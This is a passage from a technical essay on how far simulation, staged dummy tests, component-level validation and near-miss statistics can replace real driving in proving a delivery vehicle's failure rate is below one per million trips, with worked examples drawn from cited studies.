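The team's other criterion, closeness to simulated failures, worked better. The team had classified the version that failed as marginal, despite its wide margin, because the pedestrian's timing and movements were close to those in simulated failures. It had classified two other versions as robustly safe because similar versions were safe too, and none of the five track runs of those two versions was unsafe. Closeness to simulated failures may therefore be a better guide than the margin, although five clean runs are still consistent with a failure probability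 of up to 45%.

Fremont and colleagues also re-simulated four of the track runs, using the pedestrian's actual timing from the track. They compared the car's real and simulated paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation in position or time. If they knew an upper limit on this deviation, they could transfer certain safety proofs from simulation to reality. The average deviation for each run was between 5 and 11 metres or seconds, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

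### The dummy pedestrian is also a model

A critic can object that a staged test is itself a simulation. Companies won't let children run in front of their vehicles, so they have to use dummies. The dummy in the track tests stood on a platform that a motor pulled along a straight line, and an operator started it by hand when a countdown ended. The dummy's makers designed it to look like a person to the car's sensors, but it could not react to the car as a real child might, by stopping, turning back or running faster.

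A staged test is also partly artificial, but it replaces much less of reality than a computer simulation does. The vehicle's camera, software and brakes are real, and so is the road surface. If dirt on the lens or a wet road causes failures, tests under those conditions can reveal them even if nobody has modelled the effect.

Errors in a staged test also matter much less than errors in a simulation of every trip. Let t be the probability that the vehicle fails in a staged scenario from A, and let h be the probability that it passes the staged version but would fail in the corresponding real event. Then

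P(fail given A) ≤ t + h

and the part of the failure rate inside A is at most P(A) × (t + h). With 1,000 clean tests, t is at most 0.3%. If the dummy hides failures in a further 0.2% of the events, the limit for A rises from 0.3 to 0.5 per million trips. Under the assumption that nothing fails outside A, the company can tolerate an h of up to 0.7%. A simulator of every trip would have to keep m below one in a million.

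The company cannot measure h directly, but it can check one likely cause of hidden failures by comparing how well the camera detects dummies with how well it detects real pedestrians walking at a safe distance. If about 430 random comparisons showed no disagreement, they would put an upper bound of 0.7% on the probability of one. This is a practical number of tests, but it covers only differences in detection. The company would still have to consider how a child moves in response to the vehicle.

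### Filling in untested scenarios by assuming smoothness

Random trials leave some scenarios untested, however many the company runs. The company could try to cover the rest by assuming that the gap changes gradually between similar scenarios. If the simulated margin is 20 centimetres too wide when a child runs at 2 metres per second, it is probably not 5 metres too wide at 2.1 metres per second.

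A Lipschitz constant, L, makes this precise. It is a limit on how fast a quantity can change, so that moving a distance r away from a tested scenario changes the gap by at most L × r. This gives

gap in any scenario ≤ gap in the nearest tested scenario + L × r

If every possible scenario is close to a tested one, the largest measured gap plus a small allowance is a valid d for all of them, with no random fraction left uncovered.

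*Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) uses a related smoothness assumption with a single variable, the walking speed commanded of a four-legged robot. The margin describes how closely the robot kept to that speed. After each test, the method fits a curve to the measured gaps and chooses the next speed where the gap could still be largest. The user must supply a limit on how strongly the curve can vary.

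In the laboratory, this procedure limited the average gap between the real and simulated margins to 0.105 metres per second. The worst simulated margin was 0.014, just enough to pass, so the real margin could be as low as −0.091. The real robot did fail at its top speed, with a margin of −0.045, probably because its battery was losing charge.

On an outdoor stone ramp, the limit on the gap was 0.127. A value of d measured only in the laboratory would have been too small for the ramp. Slope and battery charge also affect the gap, so a complete set of tests would have to vary them as well as the speed.

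Each additional variable multiplies the number of tests. Suppose the company tests ten values of each variable in every combination:

| Number of variables | Real tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1 million |
| 10 | 10 billion |

The track scenario had three variables: when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. Testing every combination of ten values for each variable would take a thousand runs, or 20 full days at the track's rate of 25 runs per half day. Adding the sun's height, the wetness of the road, the child's size, dirt on the camera and a few other conditions would bring the number of variables to ten. Testing every combination would then take ten billion runs, or about 800,000 years at 250 working days a year.

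The grid also becomes less effective as the number of variables grows. If each variable runs from 0 to 1 and the ten values are evenly spaced, the scenario furthest from any test is 0.09 from the nearest one with three variables, but 0.16 with ten. With an L of 2 metres per unit, the allowance for untested scenarios grows from 17 to 32 centimetres, even though the larger grid has ten million times as many tests.

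### Simulation-gap functions

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, replace the single number d with a function, so that the allowance can be large in some situations and small in others. They compare a simple mathematical model of a robot with a detailed simulator. At each of many sample states, such as a position and heading, they run the simulator repeatedly for one time step and average the results. They then fit a function that is at least as large as the measured gap at every sample state, and add two allowances:

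γ(x, u) = fitted gap + L × r + δ

Here x is the robot's state, u is the command it receives, r is the largest distance from any state to a sampled one, and δ allows for random errors in the averages. Control software that works for every error up to γ in the mathematical model should then also work in the detailed simulator.

The team tried this on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Their earlier version of the method, published in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024), ignored random variation in the simulator. Control software based on that version collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point. With the new method, there were no collisions in 1,000 runs. The formal guarantee is weaker than this result suggests, because it applies to the average path and not to every run.

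Complete coverage requires a very large number of samples even with only three variables. The TurtleBot's state has two coordinates and a heading, and the stated value of r is 0.017. Covering all its possible states with balls of this radius takes at least 4.9 million sample states. Running each of the 441 possible commands 1,000 times from every sample state would take more than 2 trillion simulator steps. Sangeerth and colleagues report 8.7 hours of data collection, which is hard to reconcile with complete coverage.

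The team compares two computer models, so the guarantee carries over to a physical robot only if the detailed simulator closely matches reality. The team leaves using real data to measure the gap between that simulator and reality to future work. To measure it, a company would need a real trial for each simulator step and could not easily put a vehicle into millions of exact starting states.

The guarantee also depends on L, which can be estimated from data, as Sangeerth and colleagues point out. But such an estimate reflects only the changes between sampled states. If the gap rises sharply and falls again between two neighbouring samples, the data don't show it.

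Driving software can produce such sharp changes because a slight difference in timing can change its decisions. When Fremont and colleagues replayed their track recordings, they attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning software that alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In five track runs of one version, the smallest distance to the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. With differences this large between runs of the same version, a smooth function of the three variables can at best describe the average margin.

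### Letting earlier results choose the next test

A company that cannot cover every scenario can still try to make each real test as informative as possible. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) choose real tests in small batches, using results from simulation and from all earlier real tests.

One method starts with a few random real tests and trains a model on the results to predict how badly the real system would perform in other scenarios. It then corrects these predictions with simulated results from similar scenarios. The correction is a control variate, so the simulated results have more influence where they correlate well with the model's predictions.

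The method chooses each batch by first selecting scenarios unlike those already tested. It keeps the ones with a high predicted risk, sorts them into groups of similar scenarios and tests one from each group, so that the batch doesn't repeat the same failure. It then adds the results to the data and retrains the model before choosing the next batch.

The only new experiment on a physical system used a four-legged robot that had to follow commands for its speed and turning rate. A test counted as a failure if the robot's average error in following the command was large. Of the 30 real tests, 10 of them random, about 60% were failures and about 20% were severe failures. With a competing method, 50% were failures and none were severe. The failures were not rare, and they were not dangerous either, since they typically happened when the robot's obstacle avoidance stopped it near a cardboard boundary.

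In a driving task, a detailed simulation stood in for reality, and replayed recordings served as the simulator. The method found failures in about 32% of 170 tests, while random selection found them in 21% to 23%. But a variant that ignored the replays found failures in 35% of 150 tests, although those failures were less varied. The correlation between the replays and the predictions was only about 0.15 near failures. On a set of real camera images with synthetic copies, where the correlation was about 0.5, using the copies raised the share of failures from 17% to 24%.

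In a third task, with a simulated robot arm, the method also found scenarios in which the less demanding simulator predicted success but the more demanding one produced a failure. Active selection can thus find failures that the less demanding simulator misses, at least when they are common enough for the model to learn where they occur.

None of these percentages is a failure rate, because the method chose most of the scenarios for their predicted risk. Importance weights could correct for this if every scenario had a known chance of selection. But after the initial random tests, the method excludes scenarios with a low predicted risk, and no weight can make up for scenarios that are never selected. Parashar and colleagues state that they aim to find varied failures, not to estimate an overall rate.

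Finding more failures does not necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite Adams's study of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Repairing many such faults may reduce the failure rate less than repairing one that causes a failure every five years. A company that wants to reduce p_R should therefore also consider how often the scenario behind each failure occurs.

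### Failures outside the danger zone

The company could reserve some real tests for scenarios that look safe in simulation. Random driving would use most of these tests on ordinary trips, so the company might instead divide all scenarios into types and test each type equally often. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if a fault affects only one of n types, equal testing is more likely than random driving to reveal it when that type makes up less than 1/n of actual trips. Random driving is better when the type is more common than that.

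Splitting 10,000 tests equally among 100 types of trip gives each type 100 tests. Suppose the vehicle fails in one of every 50 trips of a type that occurs once in 10,000 trips, or two failures per million trips overall. Equal testing has an 87% chance of revealing the fault, while 10,000 random trips have only a 2% chance. If the fault instead causes one failure in 1,000 trips of a type that makes up half of all driving, random trips have an over 99% chance of revealing it, and equal testing has about a 10% chance.

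Equal testing worked well for the rare type because the vehicle failed often within it. Engineers have to define the types so that an unknown fault is common in one of them, which requires some idea of what could go wrong. If nobody has thought of salt on the camera, its effects will be spread across many types and rare in each. The two-worlds proof for chosen tests showed that a tester who does not know where a fault lies has to test nearly every place it could be.

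Targeted testing therefore makes it practical to test for failures that the simulator predicts or nearly predicts. A few hundred or a few thousand staged tests can show whether the vehicle copes with a child in low sun, even if the simulator gets the exact braking distance wrong. For failures whose cause the simulator leaves out, the company still relies on ordinary driving. If it completes 100,000 trips outside A without a failure, the failure rate there could still be as high as 30 per million trips.

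Without more driving, the company has to justify a further factor of 60 to claim that the true figure is at most 0.5. It could do so only with knowledge of how the vehicle and the simulator work, such as evidence that the simulated camera, tyres and brakes behave like the real ones under the conditions that could cause a failure.

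## Validating the simulator part by part

Engineers usually gather such evidence by testing the parts separately. They compare the simulated camera with the real camera and the simulated brakes with the real brakes, then work out how far the complete simulation could differ from the complete vehicle. This is another objection to premise 4, because a rare system failure often combines less rare events in the parts, and an event that happens once in 1,000 trips takes far fewer trials to measure than one that happens once in a million.

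### Two events at one in a thousand

Suppose the delivery vehicle's simulator misses a collision only if two mismatches occur on the same trip: the real camera detects an obstacle late while the simulated camera detects it in time, and the real road is slippery while the simulated road is not. Either mismatch alone is harmless, because the vehicle can stop if it detects the obstacle early or if the road has good grip.

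The company can check the camera and the road without putting anyone at risk. Every trip passes obstacles at a safe distance, which shows how early the camera detects them, and a short braking test on an empty stretch of road measures the grip. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials of each without such an event show that each happens on at most one trip in 1,000. If the two are independent, the probability that both happen on the same trip is at most

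1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million

About 3,350 trials of each part would be enough to reach the limit of 0.8 per million that the company needs for m. The paired method needs 3.75 million trips to reach the same limit.

The saving depends on a missed collision requiring both events. If either event were enough, m could be as high as the sum of their probabilities. This limit holds even if the events are related, but testing would then have to show that each probability is below about 0.4 per million, which takes 7.5 million trials of each part. Testing part by part therefore helps most when one part can make up for another's error.

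### When heavy rain causes both

Heavy rain can blur the camera image and make the road slippery at the same time. Suppose this happens on one trip in 10,000 and the simulator reproduces neither effect. Then m is at least 100 per million, a hundred times the calculated limit. Each event may still happen on fewer than one trip in 1,000, so both measured limits can be correct even though multiplying them gives a limit that is too low.

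If the company records both the camera and the road on the same 3,000 trips, there is only about a 26% chance that any trip has such rain. If none does, neither record shows a problem, and the company sees no sign that the two are connected.

Unless we assume something about how the events are related, they can coincide as often as the rarer one happens, here up to 1,000 times per million trips. To show directly that they coincide at most 0.8 times per million trips, the company must observe both parts on 3.75 million trips. Butler and Finelli found the same obstacle with backup software.

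A company that knows about the rain could allow 0.4 missed failures per million trips from heavy rain and 0.4 from all other trips. Heavy rain affects one trip in 10,000, so both errors may coincide on at most 0.4% of those trips, and 750 clean tests in heavy rain would show that they do not exceed this limit. For the other trips, about 4,750 trials of each part are enough if the errors are independent there. The total is about 10,000 tests. But snow, fallen leaves and road salt can also affect the camera and the road together, and the company has to think of each one before it can test for it.

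A system can also fail even when every part passes its own test. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes three composed systems of AI agent software whose checks worked as designed but did not cover every error in the inputs. One system for handling maps checked that an image file was readable and not blank, so it accepted a readable image from the wrong source in all ten variants of the test. More trials of the check itself would not have exposed the problem, because the check met its specification.

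### Passing the worst case from part to part

To multiply component rates, engineers need a list of the errors that combine to cause a failure. *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (Reeb, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at Bosch that needs neither such a list nor real tests of the complete system.

In the delivery vehicle, the camera turns a scene into an estimated distance, the planning software turns the distance into a brake command, and the brakes turn the command into a stopping distance. The vehicle fails if the stopping distance exceeds a threshold. The company has measured inputs and outputs for each real part, perhaps on separate test benches. It then proceeds as follows:

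1. It runs the complete simulation on a sample of inputs and records every signal that passes from one part to the next.
2. It estimates how far these simulated inputs are from the inputs in actual use.
3. It gives each measurement of the real camera a weight, as if that input were more or less common. Among all weightings that keep the real inputs within the distance from step 2, it finds the one that puts the real outputs furthest from the simulated outputs.
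4. It uses this worst-case distance as the limit on the inputs of the planning software, and repeats the calculation there and then for the brakes.
5. Among all distributions of stopping distance within the final limit, it finds the one with the highest probability of exceeding the threshold. This probability is the upper limit on the real failure rate.

The calculation for each part is

B_out = largest D(weighted real outputs, simulated outputs)

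subject to D(weighted real inputs, simulated inputs) ≤ B_in

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. D measures the distance between two distributions. Reeb and colleagues mainly use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares samples through a similarity function, k. For two identical values k is 1, and it falls towards 0 as they move apart. With x and x′ as real values and y and y′ as simulated ones,

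D² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the two distributions are the same, values are as similar across the samples as within them, and D is zero.

The weights allow for errors earlier in the chain. Suppose 5% of the simulated brake commands are emergency stops, but errors in the planning software could raise the share to 15% in reality. If the real brakes differ most from the simulated ones in emergency stops, the worst-case weighting treats 15% of the commands as emergency stops.

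Reeb and colleagues tested the method on eight mathematical problems from the reliability literature, using a known function as the real system. They set each threshold so that the true failure probability was 1%, and used 100 measurements per component and 500 simulation samples. In some runs they made the simulated components inaccurate, drew the simulated inputs from the wrong distribution, or did both.

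They compared their method with two alternatives. The first was the standard binomial limit, calculated from the simulated failures alone. The second was to train another statistical model of each component on the real measurements and use the difference between the two simulations as a safety margin. The table gives the range of average limits across the eight problems and how often each method's limit was below the true value of 1%.

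| Simulation | Limit from propagation | Propagation too low | Binomial limit too low | Second model too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct inputs, exact components | 1.1% to 36% | 5% of runs | 0% | 17.5% |
| Correct inputs, inaccurate components | 1.8% to 36% | 0% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Wrong inputs, exact components | 13% to 93% | 0% | 67.5% | 70% |
| Wrong inputs, inaccurate components | 14% to 93% | 0% | 67.5% | 75% |

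Each row covers 40 runs, so the propagated limit was too low in only 2 of 160. A poor simulator did not make the limit invalid, because the method uses simulated outputs only as a fixed point from which to measure distances. But the limit is very cautious. With the wrong inputs, it ranged from 13% to 93% for a system with a true failure rate of 1%. Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that such limits are higher than safety applications typically require. They suggest using the method as a safeguard before expensive real tests, or when only one part of a system already in use changes.

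This kind of distance is particularly hard to use for very low failure rates. Moving a share ε of the outputs past the threshold changes D by at most about 1.4ε, so a final limit of B cannot rule out a failure probability of about 0.7B. Limiting failures to one per million therefore requires a B of about 1.4 per million. An estimate of D from n samples is accurate only to about √(3/n) at 95% confidence. If this error carried through the chain at full size, the company would need about 1.5 trillion samples of inputs from actual use to reach that B.

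The guarantee also requires component data covering all the inputs that occur in use. Weights can make a recorded input more common, but they can't add one that nobody recorded. If no camera recording shows a lens with salt on it, the "worst case" won't include salt on the lens. Reeb and colleagues note that the number of measurements needed for dense coverage grows exponentially with the number of input variables, as it does for the grids of staged tests in the previous section.

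This condition is still easier to meet than a requirement for real failures. The camera data must include images taken through lenses with salt on them, but it doesn't need to include a collision. Engineers can spray salt water on a lens and record as many images as they like. They can often produce other rare inputs deliberately too, once they know which ones matter.

### Extending a fitted error beyond the data

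For inputs that they cannot produce, engineers might measure the simulator's error in ordinary conditions, fit a curve to it, and use the curve to correct predictions elsewhere. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced a widely used way of doing this. They wrote each observation as

observation = simulator output(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error

Here x describes the conditions, θ is an unknown physical constant in the simulator, and δ is the model discrepancy, an unknown curve for how the simulator differs from reality. δ has a Gaussian process prior, which treats it as a random smooth curve that is zero on average.

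*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) demonstrates the method on an imaginary machine that turns effort, x, into work. The simulator calculates the work as θx, and the true value of θ is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so it produces 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

If engineers ignore the discrepancy and fit θ to observations with efforts between 0.1 and 4, they get 0.562 from 11 observations and 0.571 from 91. With unlimited data, they get 0.565 and the margin of error falls to zero, so more data make them more certain of a wrong value. At an effort of 6, the fitted simulator predicts 3.4 units of work, but the real machine produces 3.0.

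Including δ, the gap between the simulator and reality, gives good predictions within the range of the data, and more observations in that range improve them. Those extra observations do not improve predictions at an effort of 6, which is outside the range. Far from the data, the fitted δ returns to zero, leaving only the simulator's own prediction. The data also do not determine δ and the simulator's parameter θ separately, because for any value of θ, some curve δ fits reality perfectly.

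For this machine, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) recovered the true value of the parameter θ only when they used realistic prior knowledge of the discrepancy δ, such as the fact that friction causes no loss at zero effort and more loss as effort grows. To extrapolate, engineers also need to know how δ behaves outside the range of the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

The delivery company is in a similar position if it fits a correction to ordinary trips and applies it to near-collisions. The fitted curve may be excellent for ordinary trips, but its predictions for near-collisions come mostly from the assumptions behind it.

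### Putting the error where it arises

Physics can supply the missing knowledge if engineers place the error term inside the simulator. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, start from the fact that many physical models combine a trusted law with less reliable formulas for particular parts. For a braking vehicle, the trusted law is Newton's second law, and the less reliable formula gives the force between tyre and road. They write

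R(u, τ) = 0, with τ ≈ τ_m + ε

R is the trusted law, and u is the state of the system, such as its position and speed. The law also depends on a quantity τ, such as the tyre force. The formula τ_m approximates τ, and ε describes the error in that approximation.

A correction to the final stopping distance, in the style of Kennedy and O'Hagan, would apply only to the kind of stop engineers had observed, but an error ε in the tyre force affects every kind of stop through the same law. Engineers can therefore learn about ε from one experiment and calculate its effect on a quantity nobody has measured.

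Oliver and colleagues require engineers to use the less reliable formula only within the range in which they have tested it. Engineers can still make predictions about new situations, because the range is defined by the part's own variables. The paper's example is a building whose materials stretch in proportion to the load. Whether that formula holds depends on local conditions such as strain and temperature, so tests of small samples can support predictions for a building that nobody has built yet.

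The delivery company could find and correct the wet-road friction error, which records of gentle braking had not revealed, by testing a tyre at its limit of grip on a wet surface in a test rig. Newton's law would then give the correct emergency stopping distance of 20 metres instead of 12, without requiring any emergencies on the road. In terms of the two-worlds proof, physics rules out a world in which tyres grip normally on the rig but not on the same surface in traffic.

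Oliver and colleagues demonstrated the process on a weight attached to a spring and a damper, with computer-generated data in place of a real experiment. They had noisy positions for weights of 1 and 2 units and wanted to predict the highest speed of a weight of 5. Their model assumed constant damping, but in the "real" system the damper warmed up as it moved, which changed the damping. They used the same equation of motion and the same data under three assumptions about what the engineer knows:

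- The engineer trusts the model completely. The fitted model came close to the observations, but some remaining errors were far too large for measurement noise to explain. Oliver and colleagues rejected the model for prediction even though the errors were small.
- The engineer knows that the damping formula is wrong but not why. A statistical error term could describe the misfit, but there would be no reason to expect the same error for a heavier weight. They refused to extrapolate.
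- The engineer has noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier weight loses energy more slowly, so the temperature and the damping should vary less. An error term fitted to a light weight should then be cautious for a heavy one.

The data supported the last explanation, since the variation in damping needed to fit the observations was 44% smaller for the weight of 2 than for the weight of 1. The plausible range predicted for the weight of 5 then included the true speed. Only the engineer who knew the cause of the error could justify this prediction.

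A single speed is much easier to predict than the probability of a rare failure, which also depends on how often each condition occurs. The physical knowledge may also be incomplete. Oliver and colleagues warn that their process cannot detect an unrecognised effect that matters for the prediction but not for the tests. Small experiments are especially likely to miss an effect that appears only when parts interact, such as heat from the brakes changing the grip of a tyre.

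They therefore recommend a pyramid of experiments, with many cheap tests of single parts at the bottom and a few tests of the complete system at the top. The tests at the top are too few to measure a rare failure rate, but they can reveal effects missing from the model. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to reduce road testing for driver assistance and automated driving, and likewise found nothing that could fully replace it. Several approaches were promising, but all had substantial shortcomings.

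### Nuclear plant models without output data

Nuclear engineers often have no complete tests. They can't, for example, set fire to a working power plant to check a fire simulation. *Probabilistic Validation Methodology for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to judge a prediction in such cases by how uncertain it is, instead of comparing it with an observed outcome.

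Engineers list the sources of uncertainty in each part of the model, such as unknown material properties, numerical approximations and the choice of equations. They remove the unimportant ones, pass the rest through the simulation and combine the results. The method keeps chance variation separate from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, because only more knowledge can reduce the latter. Engineers then check whether the resulting risk stays safely within the regulatory limit.

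Suppose the simulator gives failure rates between 0.1 and 0.7 per million trips across all plausible values for the delivery vehicle's grip and detection delay. The company could accept the simulator for this purpose, since even the highest rate meets the limit. If the rates ranged from 0.1 to 3, the company could not accept it, but the method would rank the sources of uncertainty and show whether to measure grip or detection delay next.

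Bui's group applied the method to a fire simulation in a hypothetical plant risk study, and later to the reliability of pipes. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends it as one approach to validating pipe reliability models. These applications show that engineers can carry out the calculation, but the data needed to check whether the resulting ranges contain the true failure rates are missing.

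Bui and colleagues accept a prediction only if the list of uncertainties used to calculate its range includes all the important ones. A company that left salt out of its list would get a narrow range around the wrong failure rate. The hardest uncertainty to account for is the error from using the wrong equations. Engineers can estimate this error from data for similar conditions, when such data exist. Otherwise, the method requires an estimate based on the causes of the error, but the group has not yet developed a way to calculate it.

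### Learned components

The physical approach works less well for a component trained on data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. The simulator can run the same network as the vehicle instead of a model of it, so the response gap comes from differences between simulated and real images. But there is no trusted law for how the network responds to them, and a small change in an image can turn a detection into a miss.

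Engineers often know that a network sometimes misses pedestrians but not why. Oliver and colleagues refused to extrapolate in this situation. Assuming that the network's errors change smoothly from one image to the next would help only if somebody could justify the assumption. Complete coverage is also impractical because a camera image has millions of pixels, while the largest of Reeb and colleagues' test problems had 16 input variables.

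Learned components also tend to share weaknesses. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) examined whether using several networks for the same task can reduce the amount of test data needed, as independent backups would. They found that the networks' errors were correlated in at least some cases. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional handwritten digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation, but not enough to reduce the test data as much as independent errors would.

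Copies of one language model can share almost all their failures. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another, and a fixed program scored the results. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one failed. Using a different model for one agent weakened the correlation between their failures, but choosing that model from a different company did not weaken it significantly further.

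If two parts that each fail once in 1,000 trips were connected as strongly, they would fail together about 950 times per million trips, rather than the one time expected from multiplying their failure rates. A vehicle's camera and radar may have far less in common than two copies of a language model, but the company would still have to measure the connection before multiplying their rates.

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a way to combine results from the parts without assuming that the parts fail independently. They measure how often the parts fail, singly and together, and put a confidence interval around each result. They then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the lowest success rate for the whole system compatible with all the intervals. For one four-stage system, measuring 14 quantities instead of 10 raised the guaranteed success rate from about 25% to 41%.

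This improves on multiplication because the guarantee holds whatever the connection between the parts. But the parts must be tested together, and for rare failures the company still needs millions of these tests unless it knows more about how the errors are related. Fitting a standard statistical model of the connection would take fewer trials, but Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the model is wrong, more data can narrow the result around the wrong value. This happened with the imaginary machine when engineers ignored friction.

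A vehicle's actions also change what its camera sees next. A steering network may work well on images from the middle of the lane, but if a small error moves the vehicle towards the kerb, the next images may be unlike any in the component tests. The company therefore can't collect a representative set of inputs for the network without knowing how the network will drive.

Reeb and colleagues' method requires signals to pass through the parts in one direction, and they leave feedback loops to future work. The basic version of Bui and colleagues' method also excludes parts that send signals to each other. Bui and colleagues are extending the method to automated systems that interact with people and equipment, using an AI fire watch for nuclear plants as a test case.

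One way to handle a loop is to treat each moment of the trip as a new set of parts, so a ten-minute trip with one decision per second becomes a chain of 600 steps. If the worst-case distance grew by 1% at each step, it would end up nearly 400 times larger, and the limit would be useless. Feedback can also correct errors, as it did for the small indoor car that stayed on course despite its inaccurate simulated steering. If the company could prove that the vehicle halves any earlier deviation at each step, the total deviation would never exceed twice the error added in one step. For a learned controller, such a proof would have to cover every situation the vehicle might reach, including those caused by its own mistakes.

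## Near misses, accident records and other indirect real evidence

A company can collect other real evidence without waiting for serious failures of its own vehicle. Near misses are much more common than collisions, police record the accidents of human drivers, and earlier versions of the vehicle may have been in service for years. Critics of premise 4 argue that such evidence can replace many of the 3/M real trials. That depends on how well the company knows the relation between this evidence and the failures it wants to rule out.

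### Extending the curve from near misses to collisions

Traffic researchers often measure how close two road users came to a crash by their time to collision, which is how long they would take to hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. Zero seconds is a collision, and about one second is a near miss.

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that a count of near misses does not show how likely a collision is. Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate that likelihood by fitting a curve to the most extreme recorded values and extending it to values that nobody has observed yet. According to *NsBM-GAT* (2025), Songchitruksa and Tarko developed the earliest concrete model of this kind for traffic crashes.

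One version of the method uses every value beyond a chosen threshold. Let y be the number of seconds by which the smallest time to collision on a trip falls below the threshold. For a strict enough threshold, the generalized Pareto distribution describes these shortfalls well, whatever the distribution of ordinary values (with few exceptions):

P(shortfall greater than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The number σ sets the scale of the curve, and ξ sets its shape. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at y = σ/|ξ|, and the formula gives zero probability to anything beyond that point.

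Suppose the delivery vehicle drives 100,000 real trips, and its smallest time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds on 1,000 of them. The best-fitting curve has σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.25. A collision is a shortfall of 1.5 seconds, so the probability that a near miss becomes a collision is

(1 − 0.25 × 1.5/0.4)^4 = 0.0625^4 ≈ 0.000015

Near misses happen on 1% of trips, which gives 0.15 collisions per million trips. The company would not expect to see any collisions in a sample of this size.

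The estimate is very sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. With 1,000 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.024, so all three curves in the table are roughly compatible with the data.

| ξ | σ | Estimated collisions per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.43 | none possible |
| −0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| −0.20 | 0.37 | 2.4 |

The usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% upper limit of about 2.5 per million, which is too high for the regulator. If more driving produced the same best fit, about 340,000 trips would bring the upper limit below one per million. Direct testing takes 3 million trips without a failure, so using near misses would reduce the driving by almost nine tenths.

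This calculation does not use the simulator. It replaces most of the driving with an assumption about the shape of a curve, and a company that accepts the assumption can estimate p_R directly. The simulator could supply the shape. If a billion simulated trips fixed ξ at −0.25 and the same value held in reality, the first 100,000 real trips would already give an upper limit of about 0.84 per million.

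### Five junctions in Leeds

Estimates of that shape can differ widely between simulators. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) compared simulations of human-driven traffic at five junctions in Leeds, England, with police records. One simulator moved the cars by fixed rules at its standard settings, and the other used a model trained on over 1,000 hours of recorded traffic from 19 countries. With five simulated hours combined for each junction, the fitted ξ ranged from −0.15 to −0.34 for the learned model and from −0.82 to −2.76 for the rule-based one.

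The rule-based simulator gave predictions of zero, or curves that statisticians regard as invalid. For the learned model, Liu and colleagues fitted a curve to each of five simulated hours and averaged the five predictions to get an annual crash rate for each junction. The predicted rates for all five junctions fell within the 95% interval around the recorded rate. When they fitted one curve to all five hours together, the predicted rates for three of the five junctions fell within it.

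The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Each junction had one to eight recorded crashes in three years, so the intervals are wide. For a junction with three crashes, the interval runs from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes per year. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction, without any simulation, would also have fallen within all five intervals. The team simulated morning peak traffic and scaled the result to every hour of the year. The printed formula also omits the number of near misses per hour, which the standard calculation needs. If the team also left it out of its calculation, part of the agreement is accidental.

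At one junction, the extended curve wrongly gave collisions zero probability, although the police had recorded two crashes there. The combined fit had σ = 0.42 and ξ = −0.33 below a threshold of 1.5 seconds, so the curve ends at a time to collision of 0.23 seconds and never reaches zero, where a collision occurs.

The learned simulator also produced crashes, but these were far less useful than its near misses. Scaled to a year, there were 47,304 simulated crashes at one junction and 1,752 at another, compared with recorded annual rates of 2.67 and 0.67. The other three junctions had no simulated crashes. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because the training recordings contained many near misses but hardly any crashes. A simulator's near misses may deserve more trust than its failures, because real near misses are common enough to check them against.

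Researchers are also applying the theory to real near misses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* reports that Anis and colleagues estimated crash risk on main roads using sensor recordings from automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

### Failures without a near miss

Extending the curve from near misses to collisions makes sense only if a collision is a more extreme version of a near miss. This is plausible when the vehicle brakes a little too late or passes a little too close, but not when the camera never detects the obstacle.

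The vehicle described earlier fails on 10 trips per million because road salt has left a film on its camera. On those trips it does not brake, and the time to collision falls to zero. There is a 37% chance that this never happens in 100,000 trips. The 1,000 near misses from the other trips would still produce the same curve and the same estimate of 0.15 per million. In terms of the two-worlds proof, the curve describes world A well, but the company has no data that distinguish world A from world B.

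The company could instead measure near misses by how late the camera detects each pedestrian, including people who stay on the pavement. Suppose the camera misses a pedestrian on one trip in 1,000, and one in 2,000 of the missed pedestrians steps in front of the vehicle. Multiplying these rates gives 0.5 collisions per million trips, but this estimate has the same weakness as the product for camera and road. A child between parked cars is both harder to detect and more likely to run into the road than an adult on the pavement.

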